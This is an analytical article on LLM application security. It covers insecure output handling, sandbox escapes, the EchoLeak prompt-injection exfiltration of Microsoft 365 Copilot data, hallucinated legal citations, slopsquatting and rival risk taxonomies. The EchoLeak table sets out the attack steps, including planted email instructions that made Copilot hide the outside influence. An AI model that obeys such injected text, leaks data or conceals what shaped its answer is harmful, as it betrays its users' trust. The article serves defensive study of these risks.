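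The study is still useful for judging defences. The usual one is a sandbox, a restricted environment where code can run without reaching the rest of the system. PandasAI, a framework for asking questions about tables of data, had built its own sandbox, and Liu and colleagues escaped from it with ordinary features of Python. Auto-GPT ran each piece of code in a separate container, a stronger form of isolation, and LLMSmith found nothing exploitable there. But other researchers had already escaped by overwriting the container's configuration file. Two applications avoided the problem by running the code in the user's own browser, so an attacker who sends malicious code endangers only his own computer.

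The Isle of Man centre advises against ever running model output automatically. That is right for the refund assistant, which has no need to run generated code, but it is little use to the maker of a data-analysis tool whose customers pay for that feature. For such products, the realistic aim is to keep passwords, customer records and network access out of the environment where the code runs.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent count, covering 2,888 disclosed vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers read the reports and reconstructed how each attack would work. The attack required a language model to do something in only 41 cases. Most of the others were conventional software flaws.

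| What the model's output reaches | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| A function that runs code or evaluates an expression | 20 |
| A database, as a query | 7 |
| A tool with the power to act | 7 |
| A display that renders it | 4 |
| A parser that sorts or interprets it | 3 |

The seven tool cases are closer to excessive agency. The other 34 fit insecure output handling, so that entry describes most of the flaws in this collection that depend on a model. The parser cases are easy to overlook. An application has to parse a request for a tool before it can act on it, and in the model-serving program vLLM, the parsing code was exploitable.

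Twenty-one of the 41 flaws are rated critical, the highest severity, which is unsurprising given that half of them let an attacker run code. These are records of disclosed vulnerabilities, so they aren't evidence that anyone has exploited the flaws.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI coding agents could repair the flaws. In 16 of 20 combinations of agent and model, the agent failed to fix a single flaw in at least one category, though this is less striking when a category has only three or four flaws. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests for normal function, but not both. This complicates HackerDNA's view that the entry fell because web developers already know the fix. They know it for a page that displays text, but it is much harder to make a program that exists to run the model's queries block harmful queries and still run legitimate ones.

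### Displays that fetch images

A chat window can leak data without running any code. Many assistants write in Markdown, a simple notation that the window turns into headings, links and pictures. To show a picture, the window requests it from the address in the text. Whoever runs the server at that address can see the whole address, including any secret the model has put in it.

Researchers at Aim Labs used this in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their email and files. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and it became public in June as CVE-2025-32711. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack and assign each step to a category of OWASP's 2023 list.

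| Step | Defence in the way | OWASP category |
|---|---|---|
| An email, worded as if for a human reader, contains instructions for Copilot | A classifier trained to detect prompt injection missed it | Prompt injection |
| Copilot retrieves the email while answering an employee's question | Nothing separated outside text from internal files | Excessive agency |
| Copilot adds a link whose address contains confidential data | A filter removed ordinary links but not ones with the address in a footnote | Insecure output handling |
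| An image replaces the link, so that nobody has to click | The browser blocked images from unapproved sites | Sensitive information disclosure |
| The image address goes through a Microsoft Teams service | The service was on the approved list and would fetch any address it received | Insecure output handling; sensitive information disclosure |

The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The email also contained instructions not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave no sign that an outsider had influenced it.

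The usual defence is an allowlist, a short list of sites from which the display may load images. Microsoft had one, but the final step shows that an allowlist can fail if an approved site fetches pages on request, because that site will pass data to any unapproved site. Developers therefore have to check what each approved service will do with an address, as well as who owns the service. The refund assistant has a simpler defence, because its replies don't need pictures and the application can send them as plain text. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 entry now names displays that fetch outside content automatically, so OWASP evidently considers this kind of leak common enough to spell out.

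Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the EchoLeak flaw against a customer, so the public record shows only a serious vulnerability and a working demonstration. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far when they call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. The technique was new only in that the victim didn't have to click. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

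### Telling it apart from injection and excessive agency

Prompt injection is about how hostile text gets control of the model's output, while insecure output handling is about what the next program does with that output. Either can occur alone. The pirate poem was an injection that harmed nobody, because the application only displayed it. In its account of a flaw in Vanna, a tool for querying databases in plain English, the software company JFrog also says that an injection is much less risky if the model isn't connected to anything that can act.

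Output can also be unsafe without an injection. If the assistant builds an SQL query by pasting in a customer's name, a name like O'Brien may break the query, because SQL uses the apostrophe to mark the end of a piece of text.

The choice of model affects how often an attack succeeds. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application whose model could make web requests, tried five attacks on it with seven models, and found that susceptibility varied substantially. A retailer could therefore switch models, see the attacks stop and believe it had fixed the flaw, but the attacks could return with the next upgrade.

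Excessive agency is harder to separate from insecure output handling, since it also concerns what happens after the model responds. A useful test is whether the receiving program did what its developer built it to do. The staff page was supposed to display a summary but ran a script, so the failure was insecure output handling. When the payment system pays a refund that the model requested, it works as designed, and the failure is excessive agency because the mistake was letting the model issue refunds.

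By this test, EchoLeak is mainly an output problem. The chat window sent the data out when it tried to load a picture. OWASP's standard remedy for an over-powerful email assistant, removing its ability to send mail, would not have helped because Copilot had no such ability in this attack.

The test gives no clear answer for LangChain's maths component. Its developers intended it to run the model's code, which suggests excessive agency, because simple calculations don't require all of Python. It also ran that code unchecked, which is insecure output handling. MITRE's description begins with prompt injection, because an attacker would use it to reach the flaw. INCIBE files the flaw under CWE-74, which covers every kind of injection and so is too broad to settle the question.

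People who write up flaws tend to choose the label that matches the part they worked on. JFrog presents the Vanna flaw as a prompt injection attack. Liu and colleagues, who had traced the source code, describe the one they found in Vanna as running code without checking it. For the maths component, the label matters less than the repair, which is to replace the general interpreter with one that accepts only numbers and arithmetic. The replacement needs care, because a function meant for a narrow task can still be exploited. Ma and colleagues cite a later flaw in the framework Langroid, CVE-2025-46725. The application passed the model's output to a function meant for evaluating expressions on tables of data, and an attacker could use that function to run commands on the host machine.

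## When is a wrong answer a security or safety risk?

Encoding, sandboxes and allowlists stop a model's output from running as code or leaking data, but they don't stop it from being false. If the refund assistant wrongly tells a customer that she has 60 days to return her kettle, these controls won't block the message, because it is safe to display. Whether she loses money depends on whether she relies on it.

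### From overreliance to misinformation

OWASP has changed the emphasis of this entry twice. The 2023 version, *LLM09: Overreliance*, is broader than its name suggests. It covers "people or systems" that trust wrong information without oversight, and one of its examples is an application that misleads a user because its developers built in no proper checks.

The 2025 edition put the false output first. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* lists hallucination as a major cause, where the model fills a gap in its training data with something plausible but invented. Biased training data and incomplete information can also produce misinformation. Output can also mislead without containing a false fact. In one of OWASP's examples, chatbots gave users the impression that experts were still debating health treatments that had no support.

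OWASP's 2025 text kept overreliance as a related issue that makes misinformation worse, but defined it as excessive trust by users and no longer mentioned systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the definition in the 2026 edition covers automated workflows and agents' actions as well as human decisions. Deliberate disinformation and deepfakes are a different problem, because somebody wants the falsehood to spread.

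Invicti gives an example of the automated kind, in which a coding assistant checks a company's software and files a ticket for anything broken. It reports a critical vulnerability that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The ticket system accepted the report and the engineer investigated it as part of her job, so nobody trusted a chatbot's advice in the ordinary sense.

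### Errors, checks and consequences

According to SecureFlag, the core risk is that people and programs trust wrong output, not the error itself. The number of harmful events is the number of answers, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong answers that people or programs act on without checking. Multiplying this by the average damage per event gives the total damage.

Suppose the refund assistant gives 10,000 answers a month and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. If customers or staff act on 10% of those before anyone notices, there are 20 harmful events. At $40 each, they cost $800 a month. If hospital staff acted on 20 wrong answers, patients could die.

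The next table changes one or two of these invented numbers at a time.

| Situation | Wrong answers | Share acted on | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| A better model halves the error rate | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| The better model makes staff less watchful | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| The original model's answers go straight to a program that acts on them | 200 | 100% | 200 |

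In the third row, the shop has bought a more accurate model and ended up with more harm. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, but it is easy to believe, since people rarely keep checking something that is nearly always right. The formula also doesn't account for some errors being easier to notice than others. A customer will question a reply that gives her 60 years to return a kettle, but she has no reason to question 60 days. People tend to miss plausible errors like this, so a high average rate of checking may offer little protection against them.

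The last row shows why the 2026 definition matters. When a program acts on every answer, no person checks the answers first, and harm rises tenfold even though the model is the same. SecureFlag notes that an agent's errors are often about the current state of something. For example, the overnight version of the refund assistant might record that a coffee machine has arrived when it hasn't. Its refund tool would then pay the right customer the right amount for a return that never happened.

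OWASP's recommendations for such cases include basing the output on current, authoritative sources and having the model verify claims before acting, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A model that checks its own claim may repeat its mistake, so ordinary code is safer where it can do the job. The retailer can use code to calculate the return deadline from the order date and insert it into the reply, so that the model writes only the surrounding text.

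### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A real case much like the kettle example occurred in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people who travel because of a death in the family. His grandmother had just died. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay the difference.

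Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

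The chatbot's reply had linked to the page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. Disclaimers and links therefore seem to be weak protection for a company, although OWASP recommended disclaimers in 2023. By the same reasoning, the retailer would probably owe money to the customer who believed she had 60 days.

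OWASP uses Moffatt v. Air Canada as its leading example of factual inaccuracy, and describes it as misinformation to "travelers" that led to operational disruptions. The tribunal's decision concerned one passenger and one fare. The chatbot may not have used a language model, since Moffatt consulted it shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The decision is good evidence of who pays for a chatbot's wrong answer, but not of how often LLM applications give wrong answers.

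### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings provide many more examples. Lawyers and people who represent themselves ask chatbots for earlier decisions that support their arguments, and the chatbots sometimes invent them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against another airline, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned these decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm, largely because they had defended the fake decisions instead of correcting the error.

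This account comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions involving hallucinated material. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started it in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem. He includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions that he describes as judgment calls.

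*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by late November 2026. In an October copy of the data, Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data, found that 1,492 of 2,184 cases came from the United States. Of these, 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. The database recorded a professional sanction in only 116 of the lawyers' cases. Among the lawyers' cases with a dollar figure attached, the median was $3,000 and the highest was just over $110,000.

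Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors. About 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misdescribed real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A lawyer who only checks whether each case exists would catch the invented ones and miss most of the other errors.

The database cannot provide an error rate because, as Vaquill notes, nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. It includes only errors that the person filing the document missed and somebody in court caught, so it leaves out those that a careful lawyer removed before filing and those that nobody ever noticed.

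Even the trend is hard to interpret. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The decline would be more impressive if AI use were growing, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

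However, some of the decline probably reflects a delay in finding decisions. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and late November. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, and courts issued the second quarter's decisions at an even pace, only about 710 of those cases were decided after mid-May. The other 170 or so would be older decisions that Charlotin found late. More decisions from the third and fourth quarters will presumably be found too, so those counts should rise.

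Calculating a hallucination rate requires knowing how many questions were asked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who tested legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. These rates don't measure how often hallucinations led to harm, and newer tools may do better. But they show that retrieval, the first remedy OWASP listed for misinformation in 2025, does not eliminate hallucinations.

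The consequences can be much larger than a fine. Courts normally catch other people's invented citations, but Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a case in which a court issued false text itself. A federal judge in Mississippi issued a temporary order against state restrictions on teaching about diversity. The order contained a nonexistent appeal decision, invented passages of legislation and statements from fictitious people. A clerk had used an AI tool, and the judge called the errors clerical. In October 2026 the appeals court vacated the later injunction in the case and assigned a different judge.

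### Package names that do not exist

None of these lawyers faced an attacker, but programmers may when a coding assistant recommends a package that doesn't exist. Programmers install ready-made packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone with an email address can publish. In slopsquatting, which OWASP also treats as a supply chain risk, an attacker publishes a malicious package under a name that an assistant invented. To find such names, the attacker can ask popular coding assistants hundreds of ordinary questions and collect the packages that don't exist.

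Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. They had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples from prompts based on questions on the programming site Stack Overflow and descriptions of popular packages. The average share of recommended packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for openly available ones. The samples included 205,474 different invented names.

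An invented name is nearly useless to an attacker unless models repeat it to other users. IT Brew (2025) reports that the researchers took 500 prompts that had led to invented names and ran each one ten more times. The models repeated 43% of the names in every run, so an attacker could predict many of them.

Those models are now at least two years old. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. Commercial models had barely improved since 2024, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only openly available model tested, now did about as well as the others. The old prompts may have been in the new models' training data, in which case the true rates are higher.

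The counting method noticeably affects the rates. When Churilov corrected his earlier figures, every model's rate fell by about a fifth, mainly because he had counted some correct code as errors. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code. For example, programmers install `beautifulsoup4` but write `import bs4`.

Smaller models still often invent package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of their Python package names. One model with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of its package names across the whole test. Giving the models relevant documents to consult cut the average for Python to 11.5%. A company that runs a small model on its own machines to save money may therefore face a risk that users of the leading services mostly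 no longer face.

All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names. In 2023 OWASP suggested catching errors by comparing several models' answers, or several answers from one model. This works when errors are random, but comparing these five models would not catch the 104 names they all invented. Comparing one model's answers would also miss the names that came back in all ten of Spracklen's reruns.

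Most invented names do no harm because nobody has registered them, so the installation fails with an error message. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names, roughly 1%, were registered within about six months. His list of shared names became public by mistake in April 2026 and stayed public until November. Publication made no detectable difference, but his test was too small to detect anything short of a large effect.

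At least one of the 25 packages carried malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who reserved the names to protect people. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. So attackers have used names that models suggest, but these figures don't show that attackers chose the names because models suggest them, or that anyone installed the packages because a model recommended them.

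People would probably install packages registered under invented names. tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026) describes a researcher who registered a commonly invented Python name as a harmless empty package. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, and a large technology company included it in its public installation instructions. Automated systems account for some downloads of any package, so the number of people fooled was surely smaller. The attack is also cheap, since registration is free and Churilov estimates that a search on the scale of his own costs about $1,160.

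Checking that a package exists before installing it does not protect against an attacker who has already registered the name, as Spracklen and colleagues point out. A company is safer if its programmers and coding agents can install only packages that somebody has reviewed, although that slows down anyone who needs a new one.

### Does it belong on a security list?

OWASP presents the list as a guide to the most critical security risks, but its 2025 entry includes a medical chatbot that harms patients without any attacker. Lin and colleagues propose a test based on intent, which would make this a safety failure. It could also be called a quality problem, since a spreadsheet with a wrong formula can cost a company a lot of money too, and few people would report that as a security flaw.

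The objection is also practical, because security teams can restrict permissions and patch software, but they can't patch a false statement about bereavement fares. Better documents, a better model or lawyers who check their citations would help more. Giving misinformation one of ten places on a security list can also draw attention away from flaws that security teams can fix. The practitioners who voted on the 2026 list placed misinformation near the bottom, though it ranked near the top in the incident record.

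Invicti defends OWASP's position by stressing that models now call tools and authorise actions, so a wrong answer can become a wrong action. This does make errors more harmful, but a refund that an agent pays by mistake is still an accident. OWASP's excessive agency category already covers the case for limiting what an agent can do.

A package name invented by a model is a security risk because an attacker can find out in advance which names the model will invent and register one. An installation that would otherwise fail harmlessly then gives the attacker a way into somebody's computer. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the model, the application or the victim's prompt. Someone who classed invented names as a quality problem might only check that the package exists, and the attacker's package would pass.

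The refund assistant could have the same weakness. Suppose it reliably answers "60 days" when a customer asks about kettles bought in a sale. A customer who knows that the limit is 30 could ask on day 45, save the reply and demand a refund. His legal claim would be weaker than Moffatt's because he never believed the answer, but the clerk handling his complaint couldn't know that.

It therefore seems reasonable to keep misinformation on the list, but a wrong answer is a security failure only if someone can predict the error and gain from it. Checking a random sample of a thousand answers gives a fair estimate of how many honest customers will receive a wrong one, but the sample may not include the question about sale kettles. A tester has to look for that question deliberately, as a fraudster would.

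## How do other taxonomies classify the same risks?

OWASP's list classifies risks to applications, so OWASP has to decide whether a wrong answer counts as one. Other organisations classify attacks, coding mistakes or harms to people. A catalogue of attacks would include the error about sale kettles only if somebody could exploit it, and a catalogue of coding mistakes may leave it out because the code works. A list of harms would include it if even one customer lost money because of it.

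### Attacks and coding mistakes

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems, from the US nonprofit that also maintains CWE. Its top level has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in, avoiding detection and stealing data. Each tactic contains techniques, which are the methods an attacker uses. The security company Expel counted 101 techniques and 77 narrower variants in *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (updated August 2026). The total changes often because MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026).

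MITRE took 14 of ATLAS's tactics from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a training company, illustrates the two new ones with a Microsoft exercise from 2020. Microsoft's testers sent an internal model enough queries to build a working copy of it, a kind of foothold that ATLAS calls AI model access. They then searched the copy for inputs it mishandled, which is AI attack staging, and used those inputs to make the real model approve computing resources it should have refused.

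ATLAS is meant for defenders who are planning tests or looking for gaps in their monitoring, so it often divides a risk more finely than OWASP does. For example, it splits slopsquatting into two techniques, collecting names that models invent and publishing something under those names. MITRE includes invented web addresses, email addresses and company names as well as software packages. If the refund assistant sometimes invents an email address for the returns desk, a stranger could register it and receive customers' complaints.

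Each technique also has a maturity rating of "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", where "realized" means that a real attacker has used it. MITRE rates publishing under an invented name as demonstrated, and destroying data through an agent's tools as realized. The ratings help separate laboratory results from real attacks, but neither they nor the ATLAS case studies show how often real attacks happen. CyberDefenders counts 57 case studies and describes them as real attacks on real systems, but one is the Microsoft exercise, in which the company attacked its own systems.

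CWE sorts the mistakes that make such attacks possible, to give programmers common names for weaknesses so that they can find and prevent them. In one of its main arrangements, MITRE groups the entries under ten headings, including improper access control and improper neutralisation, which means failing to make dangerous input harmless. The entries don't identify the attacker or the damage. Shifat and colleagues say that CWE explains how code fails, while OWASP's categories describe how systems built on models become exposed.

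### Risks to people and society

NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Three resemble entries on the OWASP list: information security, data privacy, and third-party components. A fourth is confabulation, NIST's word for hallucination. The other eight cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, dangerous or hateful content, obscene or abusive content, environmental impact, harmful bias, intellectual property, the integrity of public information, and how people relate to AI.

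The profile is for organisations deciding how to manage these risks, so it pairs them with suggested actions, many of them for managers or lawyers. A retailer could use it to decide who must approve a new chatbot, but it would not help much in finding the line of code that let a script run.

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from other people's taxonomies. Lambros and Wilson cite the 2024 version, which combined 777 risks from 43 taxonomies, and the collection had roughly doubled by 2025. It sorts each risk in two ways. One is by cause: whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether on purpose, and whether before or after the system went into use. The other is by domain, of which there are seven:

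- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The repository is useful for checking whether a narrower list has missed a risk. It is unsuitable for estimating how often risks occur, because each entry is a risk that somebody described in a document. A risk that has never occurred can have 30 entries if 30 papers warn about it.

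### Security and safety in one scheme

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) tries to bring all of this together. Cisco makes networking equipment and sells AI security products. The report defines AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. It defines AI safety as helping to ensure that AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values.

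The framework has 19 objectives (what an attacker wants), 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Chang and colleagues combine safety with security by making harmful, misleading or inaccurate content one of the objectives. Under it they list 25 subtechniques that are types of content, from malware to unauthorised medical advice, rather than methods of attack. These make up more than a fifth of all subtechniques.

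This arrangement is useful to testers because attackers often use a security trick to produce harmful content, for example by getting a model to ignore its safety training and write malware. A tester can try every trick in the framework against each of the 25 kinds of content and see which combinations work.

The arrangement fits accidents less well. If the refund assistant invents a 60-day returns policy, the error belongs under "Hallucinations / Misinformation", which sits beneath an attacker's objective even though there was no attacker. Chang and colleagues accept that harmful output can occur without an attack. But a coder can mark an event as an accident only by leaving out the attack codes, and their absence may also mean that nobody investigated.

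The safety half is also narrower than its definition, which includes fairness, because all 25 safety categories describe content. None clearly covers an assistant that politely refuses refunds more often to customers with foreign names, since each refusal looks harmless when read alone. Chang and colleagues nevertheless call the framework the most comprehensive AI threat taxonomy to date.

Cisco's comparison of its framework with rival schemes also deserves some caution. It gives Cisco's framework a "yes" on all seven dimensions and no other scheme more than one. It marks ATLAS as not covering multi-agent systems and tools, although MITRE's data includes entries about agents' tools created on 25 November 2025, shortly before Cisco's report came out. For NIST, the table assesses a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning rather than the Generative AI Profile, which covers harmful content at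 much greater length.

### One leak in six schemes

One part of the white-text email got the refund assistant to send a customer Mrs Hall's address. The table codes that leak alone.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Codes that fit the leak |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP list (2026) | Risks to an LLM application | Prompt injection; excessive agency; sensitive information disclosure |
| ATLAS | Attackers' methods | LLM prompt obfuscation; indirect prompt injection; AI agent tool invocation; LLM data leakage |
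| CWE | Mistakes in software | CWE-1427, building prompts that mix up instructions and input; CWE-862, missing authorisation |
| AI 600-1 | Risks from generative AI | Information security; data privacy |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risks by cause and domain | Cause: human, intentional, after deployment. Domain: privacy and security |
| Cisco framework | Attackers' objectives and methods, and harmful content | Indirect prompt injection (AITech-1.2); data exfiltration via agent tooling (AISubtech-8.2.3); personal data (AISubtech-15.1.25) |

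ATLAS gives the fullest account of the attack. MITRE's entry on obfuscation mentions text in the same colour as its background. The four codes follow the order of events, so the retailer can look for a way to stop each step, such as stripping hidden text from emails or blocking lookups of other people's orders.

The CWE codes point a programmer to the two repairs but don't record that anybody's address leaked. AI 600-1 and the MIT repository record a loss of privacy, but their codes wouldn't help prevent another leak.

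The leak counts as four ATLAS techniques and one MIT domain. An analyst who adds up codes from different schemes would therefore count one event many times, and the schemes that divide attacks most finely would add the most to the total.

Tables that translate one scheme into another don't fully solve this. Cisco's *The AI security and safety taxonomy*, an earlier scheme, matches leaks of personal data to sensitive information disclosure in the OWASP list and to LLM data leakage in ATLAS. Cisco's category includes accidental leaks, but the ATLAS technique requires an adversary who crafts a prompt to cause the leak. If the assistant quoted Mrs Hall's address by accident, translating the record into ATLAS would wrongly classify it as an attack.

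### Harm without a flaw

A fraudster can hurt the retailer without touching its software. He asks an image generator for a photograph of a smashed kettle and sends it to a clerk, who refunds him. This fraud doesn't match any entry on the OWASP list because it doesn't exploit a flaw in an LLM application. The generator made the picture he asked for, and the refund assistant wasn't involved.

Other harms also come from models that work as designed. Someone can use a model to make a deepfake, a realistic fake video or recording, of a politician. A recruitment model trained on a company's past decisions can keep rejecting the kinds of people the company used to reject. A lonely man who talks to a companion chatbot every evening can become unable to cope without it, even if every reply is kind and accurate.

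The broader taxonomies cover most of these cases. AI 600-1 includes harmful bias and lists emotional entanglement in its category for how people relate to AI. The MIT repository puts discrimination, misuse, and unhealthy reliance on AI in separate domains. Cisco's framework covers scams and disinformation but has no obvious code for the recruitment model or the lonely man. "Weaponized LLM abuse", which OWASP held back from the 2026 list, could have covered the deepfake and perhaps the kettle photograph.

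ATLAS is a borderline case because it is meant to describe attacks on AI systems but also includes some attacks that use AI against other targets. MITRE has an entry for malicious commands that a language model writes, and cites malware from the hacking group APT28 that got its commands this way.

These differences in scope can decide which harm appears most common. Suppose somebody collects 100 reports of AI-related harm. The numbers here are invented.

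| Reports | Number | OWASP category | MIT domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with AI-generated photos or voices | 40 | None | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Recruitment models that favour one group | 25 | None | Discrimination and toxicity |
| Wrong answers that customers relied on | 20 | Misinformation | Misinformation |
| Prompt injections that exposed customer data | 10 | Prompt injection | Privacy and security |
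| Users who became dependent on a chatbot | 5 | None | Human-computer interaction |

Three analysts can count the same 100 reports correctly and get different results because they use different taxonomies. An analyst who uses the OWASP list counts 30 of the reports, and two thirds of those are misinformation. One who uses the MIT domains counts all 100, and fraud is the largest category at 40%, while misinformation is only 20%. One who uses ATLAS and excludes fraud against people counts only the ten prompt injections, and could report that prompt injection causes all the harm.

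OWASP has good reason to keep its scope narrow. A retailer can't stop strangers from using image generators, so including that risk would make the list less useful to the retailer's developers. But because the list covers only LLM applications, the risk ranked first isn't necessarily the one that causes the most harm across all AI.

Lambros and Wilson, who analysed the records behind the 2026 list, report that 2,394 of 6,639 labelled records (36%) fit none of the 20 candidate categories. Only 342 of the 6,639 came from the database of harms, so at least 2,052 of the 2,394 must have come from vulnerability databases. Most of the excluded records therefore can't be what Lambros and Wilson describe them as, which is real AI harms such as facial recognition that misidentifies people and hiring tools that discriminate. Lambros and Wilson searched the vulnerability databases for AI-related keywords,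 which also matched software that contains no LLM, and many of the excluded records are probably flaws in such software.

Nearly all the records described software flaws, so the choice of databases had excluded, before anyone categorized the records, most of the fraud, discrimination and dependence that a wider search might have found. The 36% therefore doesn't measure how much harm the OWASP list leaves out.

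### Can a taxonomy be used for counting?

To produce reliable counts, a taxonomy should have categories that do not overlap and that cover everything the analyst wants to count. Different people should also place the same record in the same category.

Every scheme that assigns several codes to the Mrs Hall email has some overlapping categories. Shifat and colleagues gave more than one OWASP label to 37% of the software advisories they coded. ATLAS has one technique for extracting a model's system prompt, which MITRE rates as feasible, and another for discovering it, which MITRE rates as demonstrated. The choice between two nearly identical labels therefore changes how real the threat appears. In Cisco's framework, the script that ran on the clerk's approval page could go under supply chain compromise, which includes cross-site scripting, or under the abuse of tools and integrations, which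 includes insecure output handling.

An analyst can accept overlap between categories by allowing several labels per record and warning readers that the percentages add up to more than 100. Assigning each record to one category produces tidier figures but hides the arbitrary choices. Chang and colleagues assign every technique to a single objective, although they acknowledge that many techniques serve several.

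Coverage is easier to check. The analyst can add a "none of these" category, as Shifat and colleagues did, and count the records in it. If there are many, the analyst should examine them before deciding which category is largest, because a category missing from the list may be larger than any on it.

Consistent classification depends on written rules as much as on the categories. The table above lists Mrs Hall's case as indirect prompt injection because the application treats the email as a document to process. But the assistant is replying to the customer who wrote the email, which makes him a user, and a hostile prompt from a user is direct injection. Both readings are reasonable, so coders need a rule for choosing between them. They also need each code to have a single meaning. In Chang and colleagues' report, AITech-1.3 means multi-agent prompt injection in the main text but goal manipulation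 in the appendix.

Researchers usually test consistency by having two people label the same records separately. The share of records on which they agree can be misleading, because people who label at random will also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A negative value means less.

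Suppose two coders read 100 records and decide whether each describes a prompt injection. Each coder labels ten records as injections. They agree on six of these and on 86 records that aren't injections, so their raw agreement is 92%. If each had picked ten records at random, they would agree on 82 on average, with one labeled an injection by both and 81 by neither. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.92.

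Kappa also depends on how common the category is. If each coder had said yes to half the records and they had still agreed on 92% of them, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.84. Some researchers therefore add a second measure, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and falls less when a category is rare. AC1 is about 0.90 in the first example.

In Shifat and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 advisories with the 2025 OWASP categories. Before they discussed their disagreements, kappa was 0.76 and AC1 was 0.95. The figures probably differ because most advisories received only one of the ten labels, which makes each label fairly rare. Even the lower figure is good, so trained people can apply the OWASP list consistently to this material. But the two coders were colleagues who worked from detailed written guidelines,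 and any misunderstanding they shared would also have raised their agreement.

The evidence for the records behind the 2026 list is weaker. Only one person, an author of the study, checked the 1,200 records that Lambros and Wilson used as their answer key, so they could not calculate agreement between human coders. The reviewer labelled each record before seeing what three language models had chosen, and his first label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time. After seeing their votes, he still overruled the consensus on 553 records. Lambros and Wilson attribute the disagreement to ambiguous categories. They may be right, but with only one reviewer, they can't rule out that he read the categories in an unusual way.

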